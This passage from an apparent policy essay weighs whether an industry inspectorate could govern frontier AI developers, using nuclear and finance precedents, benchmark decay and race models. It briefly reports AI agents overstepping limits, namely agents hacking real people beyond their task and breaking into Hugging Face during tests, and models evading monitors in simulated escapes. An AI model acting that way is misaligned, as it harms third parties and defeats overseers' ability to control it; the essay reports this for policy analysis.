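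| FINRA | about 3,200 | 0.03% | 0.03% | $125,000 |
| INPO in 2010 | 26 | 4% | 4% | $16m |
| AI body of the size Thomas expects | 12 | 8% | 9% | $36m |
| Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 17% | 20% | $80m |
| Invented industry | 5 | 20% | 25% | $100m |
| Founders of the planned Standards Authority | 3 | 33% | 50% | $200m |

The real bodies don't charge equal dues. INPO's members paid by the reactor, so the largest utilities paid more than 4%.

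The last column quantifies Olson's argument. A firm in an industry of five would pay up to $100m to stop a rival from shirking, while a firm in an industry of 3,200 would pay about enough to hire one inspector. A small industry is also cheaper to inspect thoroughly. FINRA's budget is $1.3bn, according to Thomas, or about $400,000 per member. A body with twelve members could spend ten times as much on each for less than $50m.

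Closer inspection also lets the body get by with smaller penalties, because shirkers are less likely to escape.

But having few firms isn't enough to make cheating visible. A developer can see when a rival releases a model, but not whether the rival tested it honestly. As Thomas points out, much of what an inspector would need to know about training and safety tests is either a trade secret or known only to the people who did the work. Even with few firms to watch, an inspectorate would still need them to give it access.

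### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers' existing association is some evidence for Olson. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 without a disaster prompting them, and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. The Forum had the same six members this June, according to *The AI Security Landscape*, its executive director's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026).

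Elon Musk's xAI was the only major developer outside the Forum by Thomas's count in April, but it signed September's White House commitments. So did the chipmaker Nvidia, another non-member. Chinese developers and most companies that release open models are also outside the Forum.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three jobs for the Forum: identifying good safety practices, advancing research, and helping companies and governments share information. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it. The Forum doesn't lobby, so it avoids the conflict that led the Deepwater Horizon commission to reject the American Petroleum Institute as the home for an oil safety body. Its members are still free to lobby for themselves.

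Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists the criteria for joining. A company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale and that it has a safety review process that could delay or suspend a model's release. It must also publish its guidelines for dealing with risks and promise at least three years of financial support. These requirements are substantive, but they are conditions for entry, and a company could meet all of them and later overrule its own safety reviewers.

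The Forum's most substantial achievement is probably a March 2025 agreement to share sensitive information, which all six members have signed. They tell each other about ways to get round a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous new abilities, such as skill at designing biological weapons. The Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have exchanged collections of "jailbreaks", or prompts that defeat safeguards, and have used what they learned to improve their systems. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers.

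The rest of its work is mostly research and advice. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026, on subjects such as testing for biological risks and securing AI agents. Judging by their titles, none assesses a particular member. Meserole told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations in nearly three years. INPO spent $99 million in 2010 alone, though most of that went to inspecting plants and helping them improve, which the Forum doesn't do.

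The Forum also lacks enforcement powers. Thomas notes that it has no legal authority, membership is voluntary, and no government agency supervises it. The Forum doesn't grade its members as INPO does or fine them as FINRA does. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* separates reporting incidents to the authorities from the information sharing the Forum runs, whereas INPO does both.

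The Forum shows that six companies can organise quickly to produce things they all want. A company that learns of a new jailbreak from a rival, for example, benefits the same day. But none of the six had to accept a punishment, so the Forum supports only half of an optimistic reading of Olson.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might go further, but it would start with fewer companies. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account that cites people familiar with the plans, 李 reports that the founders have not decided who can join or whether the body will test models itself. They don't expect its first evaluations to cover Meta or many open-model developers. The Authority would write the standards that decide which models need evaluating, so three companies would have a large say in which of their competitors the rules cover.

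### Suspending one of five

Suppose five developers set up a voluntary inspectorate with a budget of $100m. Each pays $20m, has one vote on the board and lends ten engineers to a staff of 100. The inspectors find that one developer released a model without running the tests it had agreed to, and the board considers suspending that developer.

The budget is the smallest problem. If the suspended developer stops paying, the other four must each contribute $25m instead of $20m, or the inspectorate must cut its work by a fifth. Companies that spend billions on computing can afford another $5m. Withholding dues would be a more serious threat in an industry of small firms, or in a body whose other members already wanted an excuse to spend less.

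Getting enough **votes** is harder. The accused developer presumably can't vote on its own case, which leaves four voters, so a majority is three and any two can block the suspension. They may well want to if they have the same weakness themselves. 李 reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an open-source code repository, during a safety test. If the board tried a developer over a break-in like that, and two of the other four had had similar incidents, those two would be deciding whether to set a precedent against themselves. On a board with a seat for each of 26 members, blocking the suspension would take 13 of the other 25.

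Five companies may not cast five independent votes. Google and Amazon have both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has done the same in OpenAI. Thomas warns about "cross-ownership voting blocs", in which companies vote to protect their investments. Companies could also be biased against the offender, because if the penalty took its model off the market, the four judging it would be competing for its customers. The offender could then plausibly call their verdict a commercial attack.

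The loss of expertise would be more serious than the loss of ten engineers might seem, because developers keep some of their methods secret. The remaining inspectors might not know how to test for a danger that the suspended company understood best. That company and the other four would also no longer tell each other about the jailbreaks they discovered.

A small inspectorate would also have difficulty keeping its inspections impartial, even if it never suspended anyone. If every team includes engineers from each company except the one under inspection, a developer's engineers will soon be inspecting a company whose engineers have just inspected them. They may go easy on each other or retaliate for a harsh inspection. INPO could avoid this more easily because it had 25 other utilities to draw on for any visit. It could also circulate a lesson from one plant without naming the plant, whereas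 with only five developers, most people would guess which one the lesson came from.

Finally, the suspended developer would still be in business. A broker that FINRA expels can't go on trading, and a utility that leaves INPO puts its insurance at risk. A developer that left a voluntary AI body could keep selling its models without inspections. If it dropped the precaution altogether, each of the other four would lose an expected $100m, far more than the extra $5m in dues. With 26 firms and the same total spillover, each remaining member would lose only $16m. The same expected loss that gives each of the four rivals a good reason to look for a shirker also gives it a reason not to drive the shirker out. The offender can work this out too, so it may not take the threat of suspension seriously.

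A fine wouldn't avoid the problem, because a voluntary member can leave instead of paying. The body can't fine a company more than its membership is worth, and membership in a body like the Forum is valuable mainly for the information a company gets from it.

### What a supervisor can and cannot fix

Thomas concedes that a small membership concentrates power, so he wants three safeguards: independent board members, strong whistleblower protection, and a government agency willing to step in. He also thinks the agency and the public can watch so few companies more easily, whereas in finance the Securities and Exchange Commission struggles to keep up with rule changes from many organisations.

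Thomas is probably right about watching, but his comments on another scheme suggest that discipline may be weaker in a small group. In that scheme, several private bodies would compete to govern AI companies, and all the members of a body could lose their protection from lawsuits if one of them had a safety lapse. Thomas objects that bodies with few members would weaken "the peer pressure that makes defection costly". He says the scheme would need a minimum membership but doesn't say what it should be. A dozen might be enough, and in any case his own design relies more on the law than on peer pressure.

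A supervisor with legal powers could solve most of the problems in the five-firm example. Compulsory membership would stop the offender from leaving. Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. A suspended developer would then keep paying through its computing bills, and no developer could threaten to withhold its dues. He would also have the agency, not the members, decide which companies the rules cover. Hoefer also calls for this in the Washington Examiner.

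The agency could take over the heaviest punishments too. In Thomas's plan, the industry body would handle inspections and lighter penalties, such as extra tests, while the agency focused on large fines and on suspending models already in use. Four competitors would then not have to vote on taking a fifth one's product off the market. Hoefer would also have the government review serious penalties before they take effect. He points to a 2024 ruling in which a federal appeals court objected that FINRA could expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits of the case. FINRA then changed its rules. Such a review protects a company from its rivals, but a dangerous model could stay in use during the review unless the agency has emergency powers.

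Independent board members are only a partial remedy. Thomas wants them to outnumber the industry's representatives, but he would also require each new one to win separate majorities among those representatives and the sitting independents, so that the industry will respect them. If the industry had five seats, three companies could keep out anyone they expected to be tough. He would prefer members to elect the industry's representatives, but accepts that each founding developer may need its own seat until membership passes some threshold, which an industry that stays small might never reach.

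A supervisor can't create more companies with frontier experience. Thomas proposes that the body hire permanent staff, at perhaps $1 million a year for a good engineer, and he expects them to become loyal to it. This would reduce its dependence on borrowed inspectors. But many of the people it hired would still come from the same few developers and might hope to go back, whereas a broker's examiner can learn the trade at any of thousands of firms.

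Large companies can also put political pressure on a supervisor. The White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, and by 李's account it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Opposition inside the administration also mattered, so the two chief executives were not solely responsible, but the heads of two brokerages probably wouldn't have had as much influence. Thomas accepts that any agency will be under political control now that the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, and he relies on the industry body's board for independence.

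It would also be harder for the government to do without one of five developers than one reactor. When the NRC shut Peach Bottom, the rest of the country's reactors could keep running. Suspending a leading AI model could interrupt the work of millions of users, including public agencies. The government did force Anthropic to withdraw its two best models in June 2026, so size doesn't make a developer immune. But it acted on its own fears about hacking, and it hasn't yet had to decide whether to enforce a penalty against a developer because rivals had found that developer careless.

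## Can industry rules keep up with fast-changing AI?

Even if every developer let inspectors in, the inspectors would need a standard to judge them by, and AI may change faster than anyone can write one. When a technology changes slowly, inspectors know from years of experience what good practice looks like, and from past accidents where to look for problems. They can compare one company with another, and most of what they find on one visit will still be true on the next. Frontier AI falls short in all these respects, though some of the gaps would be much easier to close than others.

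### What inspectors would have to go on

Nobody has yet settled what good practice is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, is working with developers to define it. According to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially as some risks now appear while a model is still in development. A developer that tests carefully just before release could therefore be testing too late.

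INPO didn't start with a settled standard either. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, INPO set up its inspections a few years after its founding, once it had studied what needed inspecting. But the reactors changed little during that time.

AI developers and testers do learn from accidents. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents it was testing for hacking skills had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By the start of October it could resume most of its testing.

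OpenAI also built a new test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a failure rate of 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, and 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

But a test modelled on the last accident may not help with the next one. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, companies and regulators made oil transport safer, but the Deepwater Horizon commission found that they did too little to apply the lessons to drilling. The problem is worse in AI, because a more capable model can cause accidents that its predecessor couldn't.

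Comparing developers is also difficult because a model's score can depend on how the test is set up. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of abstract puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9%, which came from a different set-up, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026).

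Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released major models in the same week that September. Meta's model had the best published scores for coding agents, and Anthropic's was far behind. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, thinks the reality is more complicated because companies publish so little about how they run these tests.

An industry body could fix this fairly easily by testing every model with the same set-up, much as INPO grades every plant on one scale. It would then have to defend that choice to the company that ranked last.

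### Ten weeks and two years

INPO inspects each site every two years. OpenAI announced the limited launch of GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, about ten weeks later. At that pace, a company inspected every two years would release about ten models between visits. If inspectors examined a model on its release day, their findings would describe the company's newest model for only about ten weeks of the two years.

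Ten weeks is a single interval, not an average, and older models often stay in use after a new one appears. Besides visiting plants, INPO monitors their operating data continuously. But inspecting more often would be a lot of work. Hassabis's plan allows up to 30 days for testing a model before release. If five developers each released a major model every ten weeks and each test took 30 days, the body would be testing about two models at any time.

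### Tests that wear out

The tests also go out of date. Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, to measure what a model can do. One of the hardest was the top tier of FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Professional mathematicians wrote its 50 problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that some could take an expert weeks.

In July 2025, the best model solved 6.3% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems and most leading models solved none, according to *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025). GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026). Later that month, it solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026).

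Epoch AI revised the tier in the meantime, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the revision can't explain a rise of that size. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the tier has 43 problems, two of them public, so 97.6% means 40 of the 41 private problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes the test Epoch AI has since moved on to, which has 68 problems that no mathematician had solved by August 2026. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it, which would be awkward if the test decided whether OpenAI could release a model.

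Tests of coding ability have become unreliable in other ways. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 real faults in open-source software. OpenAI published the test in August 2024, and the industry adopted it widely. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company gave up on it 18 months later. Engineers checked 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59% of them, most often tests that rejected correct solutions. All the leading models OpenAI examined could also reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some problems, so they must have seen those problems in training.

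OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, at least 10 points of the 80.3% pass rate came from broken tasks. A rule written in March 2026 that required developers to use SWE-bench Pro would have followed the best advice available but been out of date before the end of the year.

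These benchmarks measure ability, not safety, but safety rules often depend on ability. Under Thomas's plan, for example, a high score on a test of biological risk would trigger further tests. A low score on a test of dangerous skills is reassuring because the model probably can't do what people fear. Once models score full marks, the test no longer gives that reassurance and can't show which of two models is more dangerous. GPT-6 Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, and 李 reports that it was OpenAI's first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

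### Models that are harder to watch

When tests before release stop working, inspectors can still monitor how models behave in use, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. An AI version of INPO would presumably do all three.

Developers now commonly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, the reasoning the agent writes as it works, or both, and can block an action before it does harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, call an agent monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. They tracked the properties that make this possible while AISI tested frontier models before release, and report that many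 are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Models have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told models to attempt simulated escapes, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did.

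Inspectors can replace an outdated test, but these results suggest that each new generation of models may be harder to inspect than the last. Nuclear inspectors did not face this problem, since reactors do not get better at hiding leaks. The results don't mean that monitoring has stopped working, but they weaken the main alternative to testing models one at a time.

### Inspecting the company instead of the model

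Industry bodies can change their rules quickly. Thomas points out that FINRA can put a minor rule change into effect as soon as it publishes the change, and the Securities and Exchange Commission then has 60 days to reverse it. A full rewrite often takes a few months, which is still faster than Congress can act. But an AI body would have no fast route if, as Thomas now accepts, its supervisor had to approve every new rule. If approval took a few months, a rule that named a particular test could be a generation of models out of date by the time it took effect.

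A better reply to the sceptics is that most of the rules needn't refer to specific models, so they would suit GPT-6 as well as they would have suited GPT-3. INPO already judges plants more on staff habits than on equipment, and it writes its guides to good practice so that any plant can use them. An AI inspector could ask who is able to copy a model, what happens after an employee reports an incident, and whether the people with authority to stop a release have ever used it.

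AISI's accident supports this approach. An inspector could have checked the agents' internet access, and whether anyone was watching them in real time, without knowing how good the agents were at hacking, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

Procedures are also easier to check than results. Thomas makes this point about a rival scheme in which private auditors would certify that models meet safety targets. The body overseeing the auditors would have to develop and run its own tests to know whether they were right, repeating much of their work.

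California already regulates AI largely through procedures. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on developers to design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so quickly that rules made too early may lock in bad policy, while rules made too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law should produce evidence for better rules later. But California still has to settle how detailed the companies' plans should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

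The US Navy has had more success with this kind of certification than almost anyone. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost a submarine about every three years for reasons other than combat. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy took 54 days to create SUBSAFE, a system that covers design, materials, testing and maintenance. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved. The Navy must maintain the certification throughout the submarine's service, and it regularly rewrites the requirements. When the oil spill commission reported in 2011, the Navy had not lost any submarine certified under SUBSAFE.

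But SUBSAFE is meant only to keep water out of the hull and to help the crew recover from flooding. The Navy knew exactly which disaster it wanted to prevent, whereas AI developers face several possible disasters and may not have thought of all of them.

### When good procedures approve a dangerous model

A developer could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model if its tests miss the danger. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 new models have a hidden danger, and a developer's tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones and never reject a safe one. Ten dangerous models pass along with 950 safe ones, so about 1% of approved models are dangerous. If the next generation is harder to monitor and the same tests catch only 40%, 30 dangerous models pass and the share rises to about 3%.

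The risk has tripled, but the developer has done the same things. An inspector who checks only that it ran the tests, recorded the results and let the right people decide would give it the same grade both times. Certification could make matters worse if it led every developer to use the same tests, because they would all miss the same dangers. The body could check the tests by planting a known fault in a model and seeing whether the developer finds it. This would be well worth doing, but it can only show how well the tests find faults that somebody has already imagined.

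About five weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, reviewers commissioned by Transocean, which operated the rig, studied its safety management and culture and found it "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". But 46% of the crew members surveyed thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting danger, and the reviewers wrote that Transocean's crews "don't always know what they don't know". The cement that Halliburton, another contractor, prepared for the well had repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests, which was a much more direct warning of a blowout than anything the crew could have reported in a survey.

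So an AI body would need technical tests as well as inspections of procedures, and would have to keep rebuilding the tests. INPO can concentrate on how people run a plant partly because the NRC licenses the reactor. The planned Standards Authority has no government partner to do the equivalent for AI models, so if it inspected only procedures, it would leave developers to check their own models.

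### The new reactor companies

INPO now faces a similar problem because the nuclear industry has also begun to change quickly. Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO, but dozens of companies, many of them founded by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, found that in April Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme that had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

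That number makes INPO look weaker than it is. Its supplier programme had 11 members, including newer companies such as NuScale, TerraPower and X-energy, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more. Among the other eight companies in the pilot, Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026 and three more indicated they might take part. The remaining four didn't reply or didn't say whether they would.

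The new technology explains some of the reluctance. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, acknowledges that INPO built its methods around large conventional reactors. An adviser to Aalo, one of the companies in the pilot, said that adapting them to smaller reactors "brings questions that need careful consideration". But TerraPower and X-energy have joined INPO even though their designs don't use water as a coolant, so an unfamiliar reactor doesn't have to prevent a company from joining.

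Inexperience may matter more. Most of the companies exploring new reactors have never built one, and none was running a plant when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, thinks newcomers are more likely to see INPO as red tape because they haven't seen how it makes plants more efficient and reliable. That differs slightly from forgetting the accident. Camacho quotes nobody who thinks a disaster at one start-up would leave the others unharmed, so there is little evidence that they lack a sense of shared fate.

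Morris also raises cost, since businesses question anything that doesn't add directly to their profits. Place replies that INPO saves its members money. Even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, and a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But a company with no reactor has no shutdowns to avoid, so it would pay for membership now and get most of the savings only if it later built a plant. Camacho doesn't report what the programme costs, so it's hard to know how much the price matters.

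The most charitable explanation is that the companies will join once they have something to inspect. Many have only designs on paper and are years from selling electricity. Aalo's adviser called it "too early" to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small commercial reactors. But the pilot programme aimed to have reactors sustaining a nuclear reaction by 4 July 2026, less than three months after Camacho's article. A company that expected to meet that goal was close to having a reactor that could go wrong, even though it was years from having customers.

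Timing and inexperience seem to explain more than the technology does, though nine companies are too few to be sure. Because insurers take INPO's standards into account, companies that were only waiting should join over the next few years as their plants near completion. Those that still stay out probably object to the cost or don't see the point. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often. Its chairman has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, which the newcomers haven't yet shown they share.

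If timing is the main explanation, it is less reassuring for AI than for nuclear power. A reactor takes years to build, which gives INPO and the insurers time to bring in a newcomer before it can do much harm. An AI developer can put a model into use within weeks of finishing it. An industry body would therefore have to recruit new developers before they had a product, which is when reactor companies have been least willing to join.

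## Does the race to be first outweigh the shared risk?

A developer might accept inspectors and agree with their rules, yet break them because obeying would let a competitor get ahead. The utilities barely competed, so they never had this problem. How serious it is for AI depends on how much a developer expects to gain from being first and whether it trusts its competitors to wait.

### How much the winner takes

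In a pure winner-take-all race, such as a race for a patent, the company that comes second gets nothing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a milder "winner takes more" race, in which each place is worth more than the one below it. All three authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote it.

An early lead can last if the leader keeps its methods secret, makes it inconvenient for customers to leave, or secures scarce chips and researchers first. But latecomers can copy the leader's research and wait to see what customers and regulators want. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that latecomers often come out ahead, and they accept that there may be no first-mover advantage in AI.

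Anthropic's history suggests that the race for customers is the milder kind. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company held back the first version of its Claude model for roughly six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it wasn't sure the model was safe and didn't want to start a race. He thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences". Yet Anthropic still ended up with a lead after missing the launch that made chatbots popular. By November 2026, Amodei (2026) was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* about the times the company had given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead".

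The leading developers also seem fairly close together. Four of them released major models in the same week of September 2026, although their published scores differed. When rivals catch up quickly, any one lead is worth less, but companies can't necessarily relax. If rivals are only weeks apart, a month of extra testing could drop a company from first place to third, whereas a company a year ahead could test for a month and still be first. For this reason, Askell and colleagues expect close front-runners to find cooperation harder. Market shares don't settle the question either, because many customers can switch quickly and developers most fear losing a different race.

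In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI progress. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. According to the statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A developer whose models did its research could improve them faster, and the better models could speed up the research again, so its lead might grow instead of shrinking.

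In 2019, Askell and colleagues called the idea of a race with a definite finish speculative, and thought developers might instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He could be wrong about where this leads. But a company that believes the next year will decide everything will act accordingly, and an industry body would have to deal with that belief even if it were false.

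### Racing towards a shared disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability k, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level z between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest k − z wins. Its AI then works safely with probability z and otherwise causes a disaster.

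If a team wins safely, it gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much the teams mind losing to each other. A disaster leaves every team with 0, whoever caused it. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

This is shared fate in its purest form, and the teams still cut corners. Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth ze to it, so it gains εze/µ. It also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

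z = µ/(en),

or at z = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With more teams, each one is less likely to win anyway, so it worries less about the danger it adds and more about getting ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when each knows every team's. The table uses their formulas with µ set to 2, so the largest possible difference in capability counts twice as much as dropping every precaution. The percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts.

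| What each team knows | Risk of disaster: 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. But more teams can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, meaning that capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does. Only weak teams then take risks, and they are less likely to win when there are more competitors.

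Surprisingly, the model's outcome is worse when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing. When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, so it is careful only if it is well ahead. An industry body could therefore do harm by letting its members know who was winning. But nobody in the model can check anyone's precautions, which would be the inspectors' job. A body that told members how carefully their rivals tested, but not how capable those rivals' next systems were, would avoid the harm of revealing who was ahead.

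The model also leaves out enforceable agreements and covers only one race. Real developers compete again every few months and can remember who cheated last time.

### When cooperation is worth the risk

Askell and colleagues start from a simpler choice between two companies. A company gets A if both develop AI responsibly, B if it does so alone, C if it cuts corners while the other is careful, and D if both cut corners. If it thinks the other will be careful with probability p, it should be careful too when

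pA + (1 − p)B > pC + (1 − p)D.

They draw five factors from this that favour cooperation. It helps if companies trust each other (a high p), if they gain a lot when they are all careful (a high A), and if a company that is careful alone doesn't lose too much (B isn't too low). It also helps if a company gains little by cheating a careful rival (a low C) and if everyone suffers badly when nobody is careful (a low D). This last factor, which they call "shared downside", is the shared-fate condition.

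The inequality shows why a shared downside may not be enough to keep companies careful. A company that is almost sure its rival will be careful gives D almost no weight, so its decision depends mostly on whether A is greater than C. Fear of what happens when everybody cuts corners does little to stop a company that expects to be the only one doing it. That fear matters more if cutting corners now would lead the others to do the same later.

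Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot by getting to market early, don't race each other to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. So a race to be first doesn't have to ruin safety if carelessness is expensive enough.

### The five firms in a race

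Suppose the five firms in the invented industry are also racing for a prize of $500bn in future profits. As before, the precaution costs each firm $0.4bn, and each ends up $0.2bn better off if all five take it than if none does. But the precaution now also takes time. A firm that delays alone loses one percentage point of the prize, or $5bn, and a firm that cheats while the other four delay gains the same amount.

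| Situation | Effect of the precautions | Effect of the race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five comply | +$0.2bn | 0 | +$0.2bn |
| A firm cheats while four comply | +$0.4bn | +$5bn | +$5.4bn |
| A firm complies alone | −$0.2bn | −$5bn | −$5.2bn |
| All five comply, but an outsider takes one point from each | +$0.2bn | −$5bn | −$4.8bn |

If all five firms delay equally, the race losses cancel out, as in the earlier example of extra testing, and each firm is still $0.2bn ahead. But a firm that cheats now gains $5.2bn compared with complying, rather than $0.2bn. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed $10.4bn to deter cheating, and any member of a voluntary scheme would leave rather than pay that.

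A larger spillover wouldn't reduce the $5.2bn, because a firm that cheats doesn't bear the losses it causes its rivals. Shared fate gives each firm a reason to want the others to follow the rule, but a reason to follow it itself only if its own cheating would end the arrangement.

Suppose it would. The firms face the same choice every period, and if one cheats, the others notice by the next period and stop complying for good. Let w be the weight a firm gives to the next period compared with this one. Complying for ever is then worth 0.2 + 0.2w + 0.2w² + …, or 0.2/(1 − w), in billions of dollars. Cheating is worth 5.4 once and nothing afterwards. The firm complies if

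0.2/(1 − w) ≥ 5.4,

which means that w must be about 0.96 or more. Without the race, a cheat would get only 0.4, and a weight of 0.5 would be enough. If rivals take two periods to notice the cheating, w must be at least 0.98.

This requirement is harder to meet when periods are longer. If a period is a year, the firm must value next year's profits almost as highly as this year's, which is hard for a start-up that may run out of money. If it is ten weeks, the time between two of OpenAI's launches in 2026, a weight of 0.96 per period equals about 0.82 per year, which is easier to imagine. Fast releases therefore help cooperation in one way, because companies can punish a cheat sooner.

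But w also depends on the chance that there won't be another period. Even a firm that cared about the future as much as the present would cheat if it thought there was more than about a 4% chance that this round would settle the race. A company that believes it is close to automating its own research could easily put the chance higher than that. The threat of retaliation is therefore weakest in the round that developers expect to matter most.

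Shared fate can outweigh the race in this example, but only if the spillover is very large. If it were $50bn instead of $5bn, complying together would be worth $3.8bn to each firm in every period, while a firm that cheated alone would get $9bn once. The firms would cooperate if they gave the future a weight of at least about 0.58. A firm would take the precaution alone if its own accident would cost it more than $270bn. Few companies have that much to lose, so a company may be unable to bear the full cost of the worst disasters, even if it believes they could happen.

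### Anthropic's changed promise

The closest thing to a test of one developer being cautious on its own is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy defined capability levels, specified the safeguards each required, and included a commitment to pause development. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would have stopped training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026.

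PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* attributes the remark about competitors "blazing ahead" that Thomas quotes to Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer. Five months later, Kaplan signed the employees' statement asking for ways to slow everyone down. These positions are consistent, as the five-firm example shows: a firm loses $5.2bn if it complies alone but gains if everyone complies.

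Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused and the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this had not yet happened. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected to lose too much by keeping it, not because it had paused and lost ground.

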